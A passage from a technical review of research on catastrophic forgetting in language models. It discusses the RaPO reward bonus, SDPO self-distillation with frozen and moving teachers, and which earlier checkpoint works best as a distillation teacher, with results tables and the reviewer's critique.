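Lou and colleagues also found that GRPO forgets less than supervised fine-tuning but still too much. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B to recognise 200 kinds of image over ten tasks of 20 kinds each, with five labelled examples per kind. GRPO gives equally correct answers the same reward, even though some had drifted much further than others from the policy saved after the previous task.

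Their method, RaPO, adds a bonus for staying close:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\exp(-\alpha D)$$

where $D$ is the average over the answer's tokens of the current policy's log-probability minus the old policy's, with negative averages set to zero. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the bonus and how quickly it shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 1$, a correct answer with a drift of 0.1 gets 1.18 and a correct answer with a drift of 1 gets 1.07. A wrong answer gets at most 0.20. The bonus therefore mainly decides between answers of similar quality, whereas an ordinary KL penalty takes no account of how good each answer is.

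To test the idea, the researchers changed the rewards in groups where every answer was correct. Rewarding only the answers with low drift reduced forgetting, while rewarding only those with high drift made it worse. This is good evidence that drift on the current task can affect old skills. But it doesn't show that these groups cause the forgetting in ordinary GRPO, where a group of equally rewarded answers has zero advantages and so produces no update from the reward.

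The experiment may also favour measuring drift on the current task. Every step uses the same kind of question about an image, so the old and new inputs are fairly similar, which is the condition Luo and colleagues set. Testing RaPO on their sequence, where the tasks differ much more, would be more informative.

### When the model teaches itself

On-policy data doesn't guarantee that distillation preserves old skills. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees extra information, such as feedback or a solution. The student answers without this information, and the teacher supplies the target for each token.

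The models trained on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first. It scored 56.4% on maths after the first stage, compared with GRPO's 44.7%, and 65.7% on science after the second, compared with GRPO's 56.4%. After all four stages, SDPO's maths score had fallen to 34.4%. Its tool use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

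Letting the teacher follow the student made matters worse. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, performance collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. A separate test on maths alone shows that the timing of the updates matters. These are average scores on five benchmarks:

| Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 67.4 |
| Frozen | 71.9 |
| Moves 5% at every step | 65.3 |
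| Moves 40% every ten steps | 71.8 |
| Full copy of the student every ten steps | 72.9 |

Ten moves of 5% add up to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40), so the two moving teachers keep up with the student about equally well, but one stays fixed for ten steps at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a teacher that changes at every step picks up the student's errors and passes them back, and that a signal on every token repeats each error many times. Adding the model's written reasoning to the distillation targets helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short, but hurt performance in maths and science.

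SDPO uses its teacher to learn the new task, whereas GLM-5 and Qiu's experiments use theirs to rehearse old prompts. The results are therefore a reason not to treat self-distillation as a remedy for forgetting, but they provide little evidence about distilling from an old checkpoint on the tasks it learned.

### Does it matter which old model teaches?

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, tested how much of distillation's benefit depends on the teacher. They used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They probably compared teachers on the smaller model. It learned 15 tasks in turn through LoRA, and a snapshot from each earlier task could act as teacher.

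| Teacher | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.584 |
| Original model | 0.659 |
| Latest snapshot | 0.703 |
| Random snapshot for each batch | 0.715 |
| Snapshot with the lowest error on each batch | 0.715 |
| Snapshot chosen by similarity | 0.724 |

A random snapshot did about as well as a carefully chosen one. Meng and colleagues conclude that the teacher works by holding the student near the original model and passes on little task-specific knowledge. In support of this, distilling only the difference between the snapshot and the original model reduced accuracy to 0.516, and pushing the student away from the original reduced it to 0.234.

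The table supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The original model is the purest anchor, but it provides only about half of the benefit (0.075 out of 0.140), so the snapshots must contribute something more, even if it hardly matters which one the student copies. In another test, on a sequence of eight varied tasks, the snapshot from the matching task scored 0.458, a random one 0.445 and the latest one 0.439. Drift in the latest snapshot could explain that order, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

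The teachers were also unusually alike, since each was a small correction to the same frozen weights. The student had the correct answer for every training example, whereas in on-policy distillation without a reward, the teacher is the only source of information about the task. In that setting, a teacher that never learned a skill, or has since lost it, can't restore it, so a developer who wants to recover the skill still has to keep a checkpoint that has it.
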